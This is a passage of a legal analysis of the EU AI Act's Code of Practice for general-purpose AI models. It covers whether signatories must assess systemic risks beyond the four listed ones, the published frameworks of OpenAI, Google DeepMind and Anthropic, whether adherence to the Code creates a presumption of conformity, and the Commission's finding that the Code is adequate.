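The recruitment case shows how much depends on the signatory's decision at the end of the search. If hundreds of hiring tools used one signatory's model, the signatory should have little difficulty recognising discrimination as a candidate risk, because Appendix 1.1 lists non-discrimination among its examples and Appendix 1.3 lists discriminatory bias among the sources of risk. Leaving it off the initial list without explanation would be hard to defend.

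The signatory must then decide whether the risk is systemic. The condition in doubt is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a signatory could conclude in good faith that its model makes the problem no worse than older models do.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter gave such a signatory some support. In a statement published with the Code, they urged the Commission to interpret the obligations as applying only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were mainly worried that the compute threshold would soon capture hundreds of models, many far from the frontier. Their position supports a strict test of specificity, which discrimination might fail, but not limiting the duty to the four risks.

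If the signatory decides that the risk is systemic, it has to do substantial work to assess and limit it. It might give the model 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and find that the model recommends 30% of applicants from one ethnic group for interview but 27% from another. That gap means 30,000 fewer interviews for every million applications from the second group. If the signatory had set one percentage point as the largest acceptable gap, it would have to reduce the bias, or restrict or withhold the model.

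If the signatory decides that the risk is not systemic, it does not need the scenarios, paired-CV tests, maximum gap or safeguards. The Model Report must still describe the search for risks, but the Code does not expressly require it to list every risk the signatory rejected, with reasons. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and provide that information if the AI Office asks. A decision that discrimination is not systemic would probably count as one, so the AI Office could find out about it but might have to ask.

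A risk that a signatory has rejected can come up again after a serious incident, because signatories must take such incidents into account when they later search for risks. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which signatories must normally report within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. These rules help most when the harm is visible. Job applicants rarely know why they weren't invited to an interview, and a small bias spread over hundreds of employers might never produce an incident that anyone reports.

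Signatories also have discretion over how they assess a risk they have identified as systemic. They choose the number and detail of the scenarios they write, and they set their own acceptance criteria, which they must justify. The Code's recital on proportionality allows less scrutiny for smaller risks. A signatory could therefore identify discrimination as a systemic risk and still examine it much less closely than cyber offence.

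None of these decisions settles what the Act requires. The Code's opening statement of objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance (*Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition by Zacherl, 2025).

### A minimum or a practical limit?

Several commentators treat the four risks as a minimum. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as a "mandatory floor", with a wider search for other risks on top. Strictly, this floor applies only to signatories. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers must always assess the four and should also identify other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) distinguishes the candidate risks drawn from Appendix 1.1 from the four, which "require particular attention".

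Sample safety frameworks for companies follow the same approach. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published one in which a developer assesses four "primary" risk categories and identifies any additional systemic risks. METR's November 2025 revision (METR, 2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, keeps the four primary categories.

The idea that providers in practice need to assess only the four risks appears more in short summaries of the Code and in companies' conduct than in legal argument. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* begins its summary of risk identification by naming just the four. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos singled them out as the key risks that companies have to manage "by default". Neither description excludes other risks, and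 Campos also praised the Code's lists of sources. But a busy compliance team could easily assume that such summaries cover everything it has to assess.

Signatories have reasonable practical grounds for assessing only the four risks. The drafters applied the Act's definition with the help of many experts, and a company might trust their result more than its own. Tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities are also better developed than tests for risks such as damage to democracy. And a signatory that finds an additional risk creates more work for itself and may have to delay its model.

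As an interpretation of the text, however, the case is weak. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a research report published by its digital department on 28 October, shows how one might interpret the Code. It concerns Commitment 8, under which companies assign responsibility for managing risk. The report does not bind providers or courts, but it analyses the commitment by the methods lawyers use for statutes: the ordinary meaning of the words, their place in the surrounding text and related law, and their purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that an interpretation should give a provision practical effect.

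The same methods favour the minimum reading of Commitment 2. The ordinary meaning is clear because Measure 2.1 requires an open search for risks in addition to the four specified ones. The surrounding text supports this reading, since Measure 4.1 provides for identified risks outside the four and the Model Report must describe the search for them. A recital also requires signatories to interpret the Code in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so that it stays relevant as AI develops. A closed list would work against that aim and, contrary to *effet utile*, deprive the open search of any effect. Proportionality supports dealing briefly with implausible risks, but not skipping the search.

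The Code requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four, but not to find any. A company could accept the minimum reading, search conscientiously, reject every other candidate and end up with only the four. Its list would be the same as that of a company that had hardly searched.

### What signatories have published

The clearest public example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, because OpenAI presents it as the public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the Code. OpenAI reports that it identifies systemic risks through structured processes, drawing on its own research, outside experts and governments, including the Commission. On that basis, the framework "currently addresses" the same four risks as the Code: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

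OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may help explain the match. The document also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a law about catastrophic risks, and uses the same definition for both purposes. It covers foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm", including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The word "including" allows for other harms, but the focus on single, severe incidents draws attention away from discrimination, which builds up through many small decisions. Article 3(65) does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

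The framework sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical and biological threats, and for loss of control, but none for the fourth risk, harmful manipulation. At the second cyber tier, for example, a model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating the model beforehand.

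That may be sensible, since manipulation campaigns are often easier to detect from patterns of use than in laboratory tests. But the Code requires model evaluations and measurable tiers for each of the four listed risks, and monitoring can't replace them. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more than the public summary. If it doesn't, OpenAI hasn't yet done everything the Code requires for a listed risk, which makes a thorough search for unlisted ones seem less likely.

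Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to going beyond the four. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation. It also covers misalignment, where a model acts against human intentions, and a model's ability to speed up or automate machine-learning research and development.

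Automated AI research mostly falls within the Code's four listed risks, because the Code defines loss of control to include self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models. But Google also worries that automating AI research could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks, including misuse by people who remain fully in control of their models. To that extent, Google assesses a risk that the four do not clearly cover, though it is still very different from the risks to rights and democracy in Appendix 1.1.

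Google describes a process for identifying risks that resembles Measure 2.1. Google says it considers a wide range of risks, analyses their characteristics, decides which could be significant or severe, and keeps checking for new areas of risk. Its framework has no category for discrimination, privacy or sexual images. Google's other responsibility practices address risks outside the framework, so the company may well test its models for bias. But testing for bias under a general company policy does not trigger the Code's requirements to set acceptance criteria and decide whether to proceed.

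It is less certain that Google uses this framework for the Code. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to meet their legal obligations, but Google appears not to have. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a single model, shows the same pattern of risks. It describes the earlier version of the framework as covering the three kinds of misuse and automated AI research, and as taking an exploratory approach to misalignment.

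Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's announcement listed cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation or any risk to fundamental rights. Because the announcement concerned a California law, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic does under the Code, which requires signatories to assess manipulation regardless. Anthropic again emphasised catastrophic risks, particularly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, when it explained its decision to sign the Code.

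Less public information is available about the other leading signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI but not Mistral. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares company frameworks, including xAI's policy of 20 August 2025, with Measure 2.1. A published policy does not necessarily cover unlisted risks. Mistral's absence from METR's count does not show a breach, because the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Mistral must still give its full framework to the AI Office.

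The companies' focus on the same few dangers partly predates the Code. METR's original report, from August 2024, found that every policy it covered used thresholds for model capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies could therefore adapt existing policies to cover most of the fixed list, but they had no comparable thresholds for discrimination or harm to democracy. This fits Carey's prediction that companies would favour risks they can measure with technical tests.

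The companies may still have carried out the open search properly. They may have examined discrimination and concluded, defensibly, that it was not specific to the most advanced models. Their public documents don't explain why they rejected particular risks, and CSET criticised the Code for requiring companies to publish so little. The AI Office can judge this better because it receives the Model Reports and can ask for the records behind them.

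## What it means to rely on a code, and how that differs from a presumption of conformity

Suppose a signatory's Model Report covers only the four specified risks, and the AI Office doubts that the signatory looked hard enough for others. Article 55(2) determines how far the signatory can defend itself by pointing to the Code, because it sets out how providers may show they have met their duties under Article 55(1).

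### Three ways to show compliance

Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, providers "may rely on" a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" with the duties in Article 55(1) until a harmonised standard is published. The word "demonstrate" makes the Code a form of evidence. The duty to assess possible systemic risks does not change, and the provider uses its adherence to the Code to show that it has carried out that duty. The European Commission words this more loosely on its website, where it tells providers that they can rely on the Code's safety chapter "to comply" with the Act. A provider that took this literally might think the law requires nothing beyond the Code.

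The reference to a future standard shows that codes are a stopgap. The idea apparently goes back to a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for these models. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes for the time being, possibly followed by European standards.

A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, though only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". This is stronger than reliance on a code, to which Article 55(2) attaches no such presumption.

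Providers that use neither a code nor a standard, such as Meta, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The provision is poorly drafted, because it requires alternative means from anyone who does not adhere to a code "or" does not comply with a standard. Read literally, it would require every signatory to show alternative means today, because no standard exists. That would make the permission to rely on a code pointless, so the requirement must apply only to providers that use neither.

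Recital 117 supports this reading. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* offers alternative means to providers that have no code or standard available or "choose not to rely on those". The recital calls codes "a central tool" for compliance, but it too reserves the presumption for standards. It also requires the AI Office to have first assessed the standard as suitable to cover the relevant obligations, a condition that Article 55(2) lacks. A recital cannot add a condition to an article, but the Commission carries out a similar check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission reviews whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

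This two-stage process makes it unclear when reliance on the Code would end. If it ended when the standards bodies published their text, signatories could lose the benefit of the Code months before they gained the presumption of conformity. It makes more sense for reliance to continue until the reference appears in the Official Journal, when the presumption begins.

If the first standard under Article 55 covered only the protection of models against theft, a literal reading of Article 55(2) would stop providers from relying on the Code for anything, including duties the standard did not cover, such as risk assessment. A court would probably let them keep relying on the Code for those duties.

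### How a presumption works

A presumption lets proof of one fact count as proof of another that is harder to establish. With a presumption of conformity, a provider only has to show that it met the standard, perhaps by producing its test records, rather than persuade the authority that its assessment was adequate in itself.

The authority can still rebut the presumption. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), a case about access to standards, the Court of Justice explained that a challenger must show either that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is deficient. Suppose a standard for cyber offence required 500 test tasks. The Commission could show that the provider ran only 300 or that, even if it ran all 500, the tasks were too old to reveal what current models can do. In the second case the provider would lose the presumption despite meeting the standard,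 although its good faith would be a strong argument against a heavy fine.

Under the EU's regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal, which limits or ends the presumption of conformity for everyone.

A presumption of conformity also covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. Harmonised standards normally include an annex that matches their clauses to particular requirements, so a company can start there to find out what the presumption covers. A provider that met a standard on cyber offence would have no presumption for discrimination. It would have to show by other evidence that it had assessed discrimination adequately, or that it had no duty to assess it.

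A provider that lacks a presumption of conformity does not have to prove its innocence. In competition cases the Commission must prove an infringement before it fines a company, and the EU courts will probably require the same under the AI Act. A presumption changes how much the Commission has to prove. If a provider has one, the Commission must first overcome evidence that the law treats as sufficient, whereas otherwise it can argue directly that the provider's assessment was inadequate.

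### Does the Code create a presumption?

Published accounts disagree on whether following the Code gives providers a presumption of conformity with the Act. Hacker and colleagues write that providers who sign the Code and abide by it benefit from a presumption of conformity "concerning the covered sections" of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues also write that compliance brings a presumption for "the corresponding AI Act requirements". CSET considers the presumption a strong incentive to sign. Law firms took the opposite view within weeks of the Code's publication. DLA Piper (2025) told clients that adherence does not earn them "a legal presumption of conformity", and Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) gave the same advice.

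This disagreement is partly about words. CSET uses "presumption" to mean that EU regulators "will assume" that adherence to the Code demonstrates compliance. The AI Office may well do so, since it has good reason to start by trusting companies that follow the Code. But this would be an assumption officials choose to make, not a rule of law, so they could abandon it without showing that the Code is deficient, and a court need not share it.

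On the legal question, the law firms have a much stronger case. Article 55(2) deals with codes first and then immediately gives standards a presumption of conformity. If lawmakers had wanted codes to have the same effect, they could have simply mentioned them there. They also used a presumption elsewhere. Under recital 118, which Hacker and colleagues discuss, large online platforms that build AI models into their services and manage risks under the Digital Services Act should in general be "presumed" to have fulfilled the corresponding duties in the AI Act.

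According to the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (European Commission, 2025). A rebuttable presumption is not conclusive evidence either, so this caveat leaves open whether adherence creates a presumption that the Commission could rebut.

The best evidence is recital 41 of the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI (Council of the European Union, 2026), which states that codes under Article 56 have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The lawmakers gave this as their reason for removing the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. The same recital confirms that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, so the lawmakers saw reliance and a presumption of conformity as different things.

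The recital is not binding, and because it was written in 2026, it cannot prove what lawmakers intended in 2024. It also refers to Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, when it evidently means Article 55(2). Still, Parliament and the Council adopted both laws, and no article in either contradicts the recital, so anyone who now argues for a presumption of conformity has to explain why the lawmakers misunderstood their own text. Hacker and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026, a month before the amending law came into force.

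### Biased recruitment under both readings

Even if a court accepted the stronger reading, the Code would protect a provider only for duties the Code covers, and only if the provider had followed it. In the earlier example of a model that ranks job applicants for hundreds of hiring tools, three signatories might handle the risk of discrimination differently.

| What the signatory did | If the Code is only a means of demonstrating compliance | If the Code created a presumption |
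|---|---|---|
| Assessed the four specified risks and searched for no others | It has no evidence that it considered discrimination, and it has breached the Code | No presumption for identifying risks, because it did not follow the Code |
| Searched, considered discrimination, and recorded why it was not systemic | Its reasons are evidence, and the Commission may find them unconvincing | The Commission must show that the search was inadequate or that the conclusion was wrong |
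| Identified discrimination as systemic, tested for it and reduced it | It has good evidence that it met the duty | The Commission must show that the tests or safeguards were inadequate |

The stronger reading would not help the signatory in the first row. Covering the four risks would not lead the law to presume its whole assessment adequate, because the Code also requires the open search. A signatory that skipped that search has not met the condition for any presumption about identifying risks. Even if the Code covered only the four risks, the presumption would apply only to those four, and the signatory would have to answer for discrimination under Article 55(1) alone.

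The two readings lead to different results mainly in the second row. Suppose the signatory found in 2026 that its model recommended 30% of applicants from one ethnic group for interview and 29% of equally qualified applicants from another. An older model showed the same gap of one percentage point, so the signatory concluded that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. A year later, outside researchers tested the model on longer, more realistic applications and found a gap of four points, while the older model's gap was still one.

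If following the Code is only evidence of compliance, the Commission can use the new results to argue that the risk was systemic and that the original tests were too simple. The signatory's records would help to show that it acted carefully, but the Commission could give them whatever weight they deserved. With a presumption, the Commission would have to start by assuming that the signatory had complied, then prove that the signatory had searched badly or that the Code's method of identifying risks had failed. The new results might prove either, but the Commission would be more likely to lose a close case.

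Under both readings, the signatory would also have to consider the new results in its next search for risks, so a good reason for rejecting a risk in 2026 may not be good enough in 2027.

The presumption for online platforms in recital 118 has a similar limit. It does not apply if "significant systemic risks not covered by" the Digital Services Act emerge and are identified in the models. The Digital Services Act is a binding law with its own duties to assess risk, so it would be strange if a voluntary code excused providers from assessing risks it does not cover when that law does not.

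### Is a standard for Article 55 on its way?

A presumption of conformity for systemic risk would need a harmonised standard, and the European Commission does not appear to have requested one. The EU AI Act's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* allows the Commission to wait, because it requires the Commission to request standards for all the requirements on high-risk AI systems without undue delay, but for the duties of general-purpose AI model providers only "as applicable". MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was delaying standards for these models to test the Code first.

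The standards now in progress concern other parts of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, are working under the European Commission's request M/593 and its amendment, M/613. The request's stated aims include the free movement of high-risk AI systems within the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026.

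On 12 July 2026, CEN and CENELEC adopted one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). A company might find it useful for organising its risk work, but it supports the rules on high-risk systems. It does not specify how to assess loss of control or discrimination in a general-purpose model, so meeting it would not create a presumption of conformity under Article 55.

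The 2026 amendments added a duty to request standards, but it concerns high-risk AI systems and the product laws that overlap with them, so the amendments did not make standards for models more urgent. The Commission cannot easily write the technical rules itself either. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt "common specifications", which also create a presumption of conformity. One ground for adopting them is that the standards bodies' work does not sufficiently address fundamental rights, but the Commission must first have requested a standard.

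Standards also take years to produce. EN 18286 arrived more than three years after the Commission's original request of May 2023. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the EU average is six years, and the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut it to four. A standard requested in January 2027 would therefore arrive in 2033, or in 2031 if the reform achieved its aim. The proposal would also let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity, which could help them before a standard is finished. For now, though, the period "until a harmonised standard is published" has no foreseeable end, so the temporary option of relying on a code is the one that matters.

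### What other EU standards and codes suggest

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on reliance under Article 55(2), but three older schemes show how EU law treats companies that follow a voluntary document.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Effect of following it | Effect of not following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | The company must prove compliance in another way |
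| Code of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Associations that represent companies | An "element" in demonstrating compliance; authorities consider it when setting fines | None for companies that never joined |
| Code of conduct under the Digital Services Act | Platforms and other participants, with the Commission's encouragement | May count as a suitable way to reduce a risk, but creates no presumption | An unexplained refusal to take part can count against a platform |
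| The Code | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising the work | Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance; the Commission considers commitments when setting fines | The provider must demonstrate alternative adequate means |

#### Harmonised standards

In the leading case on harmonised standards, James Elliott Construction sued Irish Asphalt, which had supplied crushed rock for a youth centre it built in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the contractor paid for repairs after cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. The contract dispute depended partly on a European standard for the rock, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret that standard.

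In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it. The Court noted that the standard implemented a directive, that the Commission had initiated and supervised the work, and that the standard took legal effect only when the Commission published its reference. The Court also held that, although the directive required authorities to presume that products made to the standard were fit for use, this presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether goods were of adequate quality under the general law of sale.

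The second part of the judgment means that even a full presumption of conformity under Article 55 would not necessarily protect AI providers under other laws. For example, a rejected job applicant could still win a discrimination case against a company that had met every relevant AI standard.

The first part is harder to apply to the Code. The AI Act provides for codes of practice, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission and the AI Board assessed the result. These facts resemble those the Court relied on. But the Commission did not publish a reference to the Code, as it would for a standard, and the Code creates no presumption of conformity. If the Court nevertheless treated the Code as part of EU law, it could decide what the open search for risks requires, and the signatories' interpretation would not be final.

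*Public.Resource.Org* took the reasoning about standards further. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for free access to four standards, and the Commission refused because the standards bodies sell them and claim copyright in them. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because people have an overriding interest in being able to read standards that form part of EU law. It recognised that standards are usually voluntary, but reasoned that proving compliance another way, such as by commissioning an expert opinion, may be so costly and difficult that a company has no realistic alternative to following the standard.

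AI providers may feel similar pressure to sign the Code, but the comparison is weaker for them. The companies that train the largest models can afford to prepare their own case, as Meta has chosen to do, while a small toymaker often cannot. More importantly, the Court based its view of standards on the presumption of conformity that the law gives them. Article 55(2) gives the Code no such presumption, and practical pressure to follow the Code does not create one, though it may explain why companies sign.

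#### Codes of conduct under the GDPR

The Code more closely resembles codes under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under Article 40 of the GDPR, associations of companies can write codes that explain how to apply the law in their industry, but these codes need approval from a data protection authority. Article 24(3) allows a company to use adherence to an approved code "as an element by which to demonstrate compliance", so adherence is one piece of evidence among others. Under Article 83(2)(j), an authority must also consider a company's adherence to an approved code when deciding whether to fine the company and how much.

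The Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-26/22 and C-64/22, 2023) that such a code cannot set conditions for lawful data processing that differ from those in the GDPR. A German credit agency had kept records of people's past insolvencies for three years, in line with its industry's approved code, although the public register deleted them after six months. The Court ruled that the agency could not keep the records longer than the register did, even though it had followed the code.

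If the Court took the same approach to the AI Act, an AI provider could not use the Code to justify ignoring a risk that Article 55(1) required it to assess. But the AI Act's wording seems more favourable to providers, because it lets them "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, while the other law lets companies use one as "an element". A court could reasonably give adherence to the AI Code more weight, perhaps enough to satisfy the Commission if nothing suggests a problem, but it still could not treat adherence as a presumption of conformity.

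The GDPR also requires an accredited body to monitor whether private companies that join a code follow it, in addition to the authority's own powers. A company's adherence to a GDPR code may therefore be checked independently. The AI Code has no such body, so the AI Office mostly has to check signatories itself.

#### Codes under the Digital Services Act

Of the three schemes, the Digital Services Act is closest in subject to Article 55, because it also concerns systemic risks. Its Article 45 encourages voluntary codes, and the Commission can invite platforms to write one when a significant systemic risk affects several of them. The Commission and a board of national regulators then assess whether the code meets its aims. Independent auditors check every year whether the large platforms have kept their commitments under the codes.

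Under Recital 104 of the Digital Services Act, following a code may count as an appropriate way to reduce a risk, but taking part in one "should not in itself presume compliance" with the law. This is helpful evidence of how the EU thinks about codes on systemic risk. It is not decisive for the AI Act, because the Digital Services Act has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 55(2), which allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.

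The two laws also treat refusal differently. Under recital 104, if a platform declines an invitation to join a code without properly explaining why, the Commission may take that into account. The AI Act instead gives providers a right to show compliance by other means. Meta's refusal to sign the Code is therefore not evidence of a breach of Article 55, although it leaves Meta with more to demonstrate.

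Codes under the Digital Services Act usually deal with one problem, such as disinformation or illegal hate speech. A platform that signs the disinformation code still has to assess risks to children, because the Act lists them separately and the code is not meant to cover them. The AI Code, by contrast, covers the whole of Article 55, so a company that would rather not look for more risks could read the four it names as the ones that matter. But the Code covers the whole duty only because it also includes an open search for other risks, which such a company would leave out.

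## What the Commission decided when it found the Code adequate

Article 56(6) of the Act requires an official assessment of whether the Code covers the whole of Article 55, so its drafters could not settle that themselves. On 1 August 2025, the day before providers' duties began, the Commission and the AI Board both found the Code adequate. A signatory that assesses only the four specified risks might cite this finding in its defence, but whether that works depends on what exactly the two bodies found adequate.

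### The test, before and after the 2026 amendment

The test for adequacy is whether a code of practice covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Article 56(2) gives some idea of what this involves. The issues it lists include "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks" and the measures for assessing and managing them.

On the first of these, the paragraph does not specify who should identify the types of systemic risk, though one could read it as telling the people drafting a code to settle them so that companies need not. In the Code, the experts did part of the identification by setting out five broad types of risk and the four specified risks, and left the rest to each signatory's open search. Anyone who finds that the Code covers risk identification is therefore judging both the list and the search.

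Member states' ambassadors endorsed an early draft of the provision, *Article 52e* (2024), in February 2024. That draft required the assessment to check the issues in paragraph 2 as well as the obligations. The final text mentions only the obligations. The change makes little difference, because paragraph 2 now presents those issues as part of covering the obligations.

The Digital Omnibus on AI then replaced all of paragraph 6. The table compares the version in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024) with the one the European Union published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

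| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a code | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who monitors whether it achieves its objectives | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission and the Board |
| What it must cover | The obligations in Articles 53 and 55 | The same |
| General validity | The Commission may grant it by implementing act | No such power |

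People who look up the article online can easily miss the last change, because *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints the new and old versions of paragraph 6 one after the other, including the power that lawmakers removed.

The test is the same, so the question the Commission would have to answer today is the one it answered in 2025. The new paragraph does not require the Commission to assess the Code again.

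### What the Commission and the Board found

The Commission issued its assessment as Opinion C(2025) 5361. The opinion's main conclusion was that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025).

The Commission found the Code adequate by matching its twelve commitments to duties in the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). For instance, it matched the Code's serious incident provisions to Article 55(1)(c) and its cybersecurity provisions to Article 55(1)(d). A companion entry by Digital Policy Alert connects the Code's testing requirements, such as adversarial testing and simulations, to Article 55(1) generally.

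On risk identification, Digital Policy Alert mentions the Code's "detailed appendices", which include the material for the open search as well as the four specified risks. Neither entry reports that the Commission found these four to be the only systemic risks. Such a finding would be strange, because the Code it was assessing requires signatories to look for others.

The Board published its own assessment, which the European Commission's web page on the Board lists separately from the Opinion. According to that page, both found the Code to be "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance. The Board's agreement gives the finding some extra support because its members represent the member states' governments, not the body that organised the drafting.

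The Commission and the Board issued their findings only 22 days after the Code was published, though the experts had already published three drafts and discussed them with the Board. The Commission's page lists no Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October 2025, so the Board's members presumably agreed in writing. Both bodies had a strong reason to approve the Code, because providers' duties began the day after the findings and a rejection would have left providers with no code to rely on.

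The findings are therefore good evidence that the Commission and the governments saw no Article 55 duty missing from the Code, but weaker evidence that anyone closely examined how well each measure would work.

The Commission and the Board also knew of the objection that the Code let companies do too little. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that some members of the European Parliament complained in July that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. Finding that the Code covers Article 55 in effect rejects that complaint. The finding would have been much harder to defend if the Code had contained only the four risks.

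### Is following the Code enough?

"Adequate" could mean that a company that follows the Code has done everything Article 55 requires. It could also mean only that the Code deals with each duty in Article 55, which leaves open whether a particular company has fulfilled those duties.

Article 55(2) of the Act supports the first reading. It requires "alternative adequate means" from providers that use neither a code nor a standard, which implies that following a code is itself an adequate means. The Commission's finding also supports this reading. If a signatory could do everything in the Code and still breach Article 55, the Code would not cover the whole duty, and the Commission should not have found that it does.

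The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter similarly wrote, in a statement hosted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, that it "specifies a way of complying" with the duties for models with systemic risk.

On the second reading, the Commission assessed the Code as a document, and that assessment cannot settle how well companies will later apply it. Similarly, suppose a tax form has four lines for common kinds of income and a fifth marked "other". The tax authority can properly decide that the form covers every kind of taxable income, but someone who has other income and leaves the fifth line blank has still completed the form incorrectly and still owes the tax.

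The 2026 amendments offer some support for the second reading. They rewrote both Article 50(7), on codes of practice for labelling AI-generated content, and Article 56(6). Under Article 50(7), the Commission must assess whether "adherence" to a code "is adequate to ensure compliance", whereas under Article 56(6) it assesses only whether a code covers the obligations.

The Commission's page on the Board makes the same distinction, perhaps by accident. It describes the labelling code as an adequate tool "to ensure compliance" and the Code as one "to demonstrate compliance". If lawmakers had wanted an assessment under Article 56 to establish that adherence is enough, they had suitable wording available. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Article 50(7) refers to the procedure in Article 56(6), where the result is also called an assessment of "adequacy", so the drafters may not have thought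 about the difference.

The Commission's assessment is an opinion, and under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, opinions have no binding force. Even if the Commission had meant that following the Code fulfils the whole duty, the Court of Justice could disagree. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* accordingly warned that the Code "does not provide legal certainty".

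The second reading is better. It fits the wording of the test and explains why paragraph 6 requires the Commission and the Board to keep monitoring a code after they have assessed it. For unlisted risks, though, the choice between the readings has a limited effect. On both readings, the Commission found the Code adequate with its open search included, so a signatory that skips the search cannot benefit from the finding. The readings differ for a signatory that searched carefully but wrongly concluded that biased recruitment was not a systemic risk. That signatory has complied on the first reading, while the second still allows the Commission to tell it that its conclusion was wrong.

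### Did the right body assess the Code?

In August 2025 the Act gave the task of assessing the Code to the AI Office and the Board, but the Commission issued the Opinion. A challenger could argue that the wrong body made the finding.

Most of this objection fails because Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission. However, the 2024 version of Article 56(6) gave the assessment to the AI Office and the power to grant general validity to the Commission, as if they were different bodies. This is probably because lawmakers expected the Office's staff to do the technical work, while an implementing act needs formal adoption by the Commission. That division of labour would not override the express definition in Article 3(47).

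A smaller objection is that the 2024 text required the two bodies to publish "their assessment", which suggests one joint document, but they published two. This is probably not a serious objection, since the two bodies agreed. It would have mattered if they had disagreed, because the 2024 text had no way to resolve a conflict.

Under the amended text, the Commission now decides and the Board advises. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so it would need good reasons to depart from it, but the Board has no veto.

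This could affect unlisted risks if a future version of the Code dropped the open search and kept only the list. Under the 2024 text, the Board could have refused to find that version adequate, which would arguably have prevented signatories from relying on it. Under the current text, the Commission could accept it over the Board's objection. The amendment thus weakened a safeguard against a narrower Code, although the Court could still decide that the new version did not cover Article 55.

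### When is a code "approved"?

Article 55(2) requires providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to show alternative means of compliance. The Act does not define "approved", and the Opinion did not resolve what it means.

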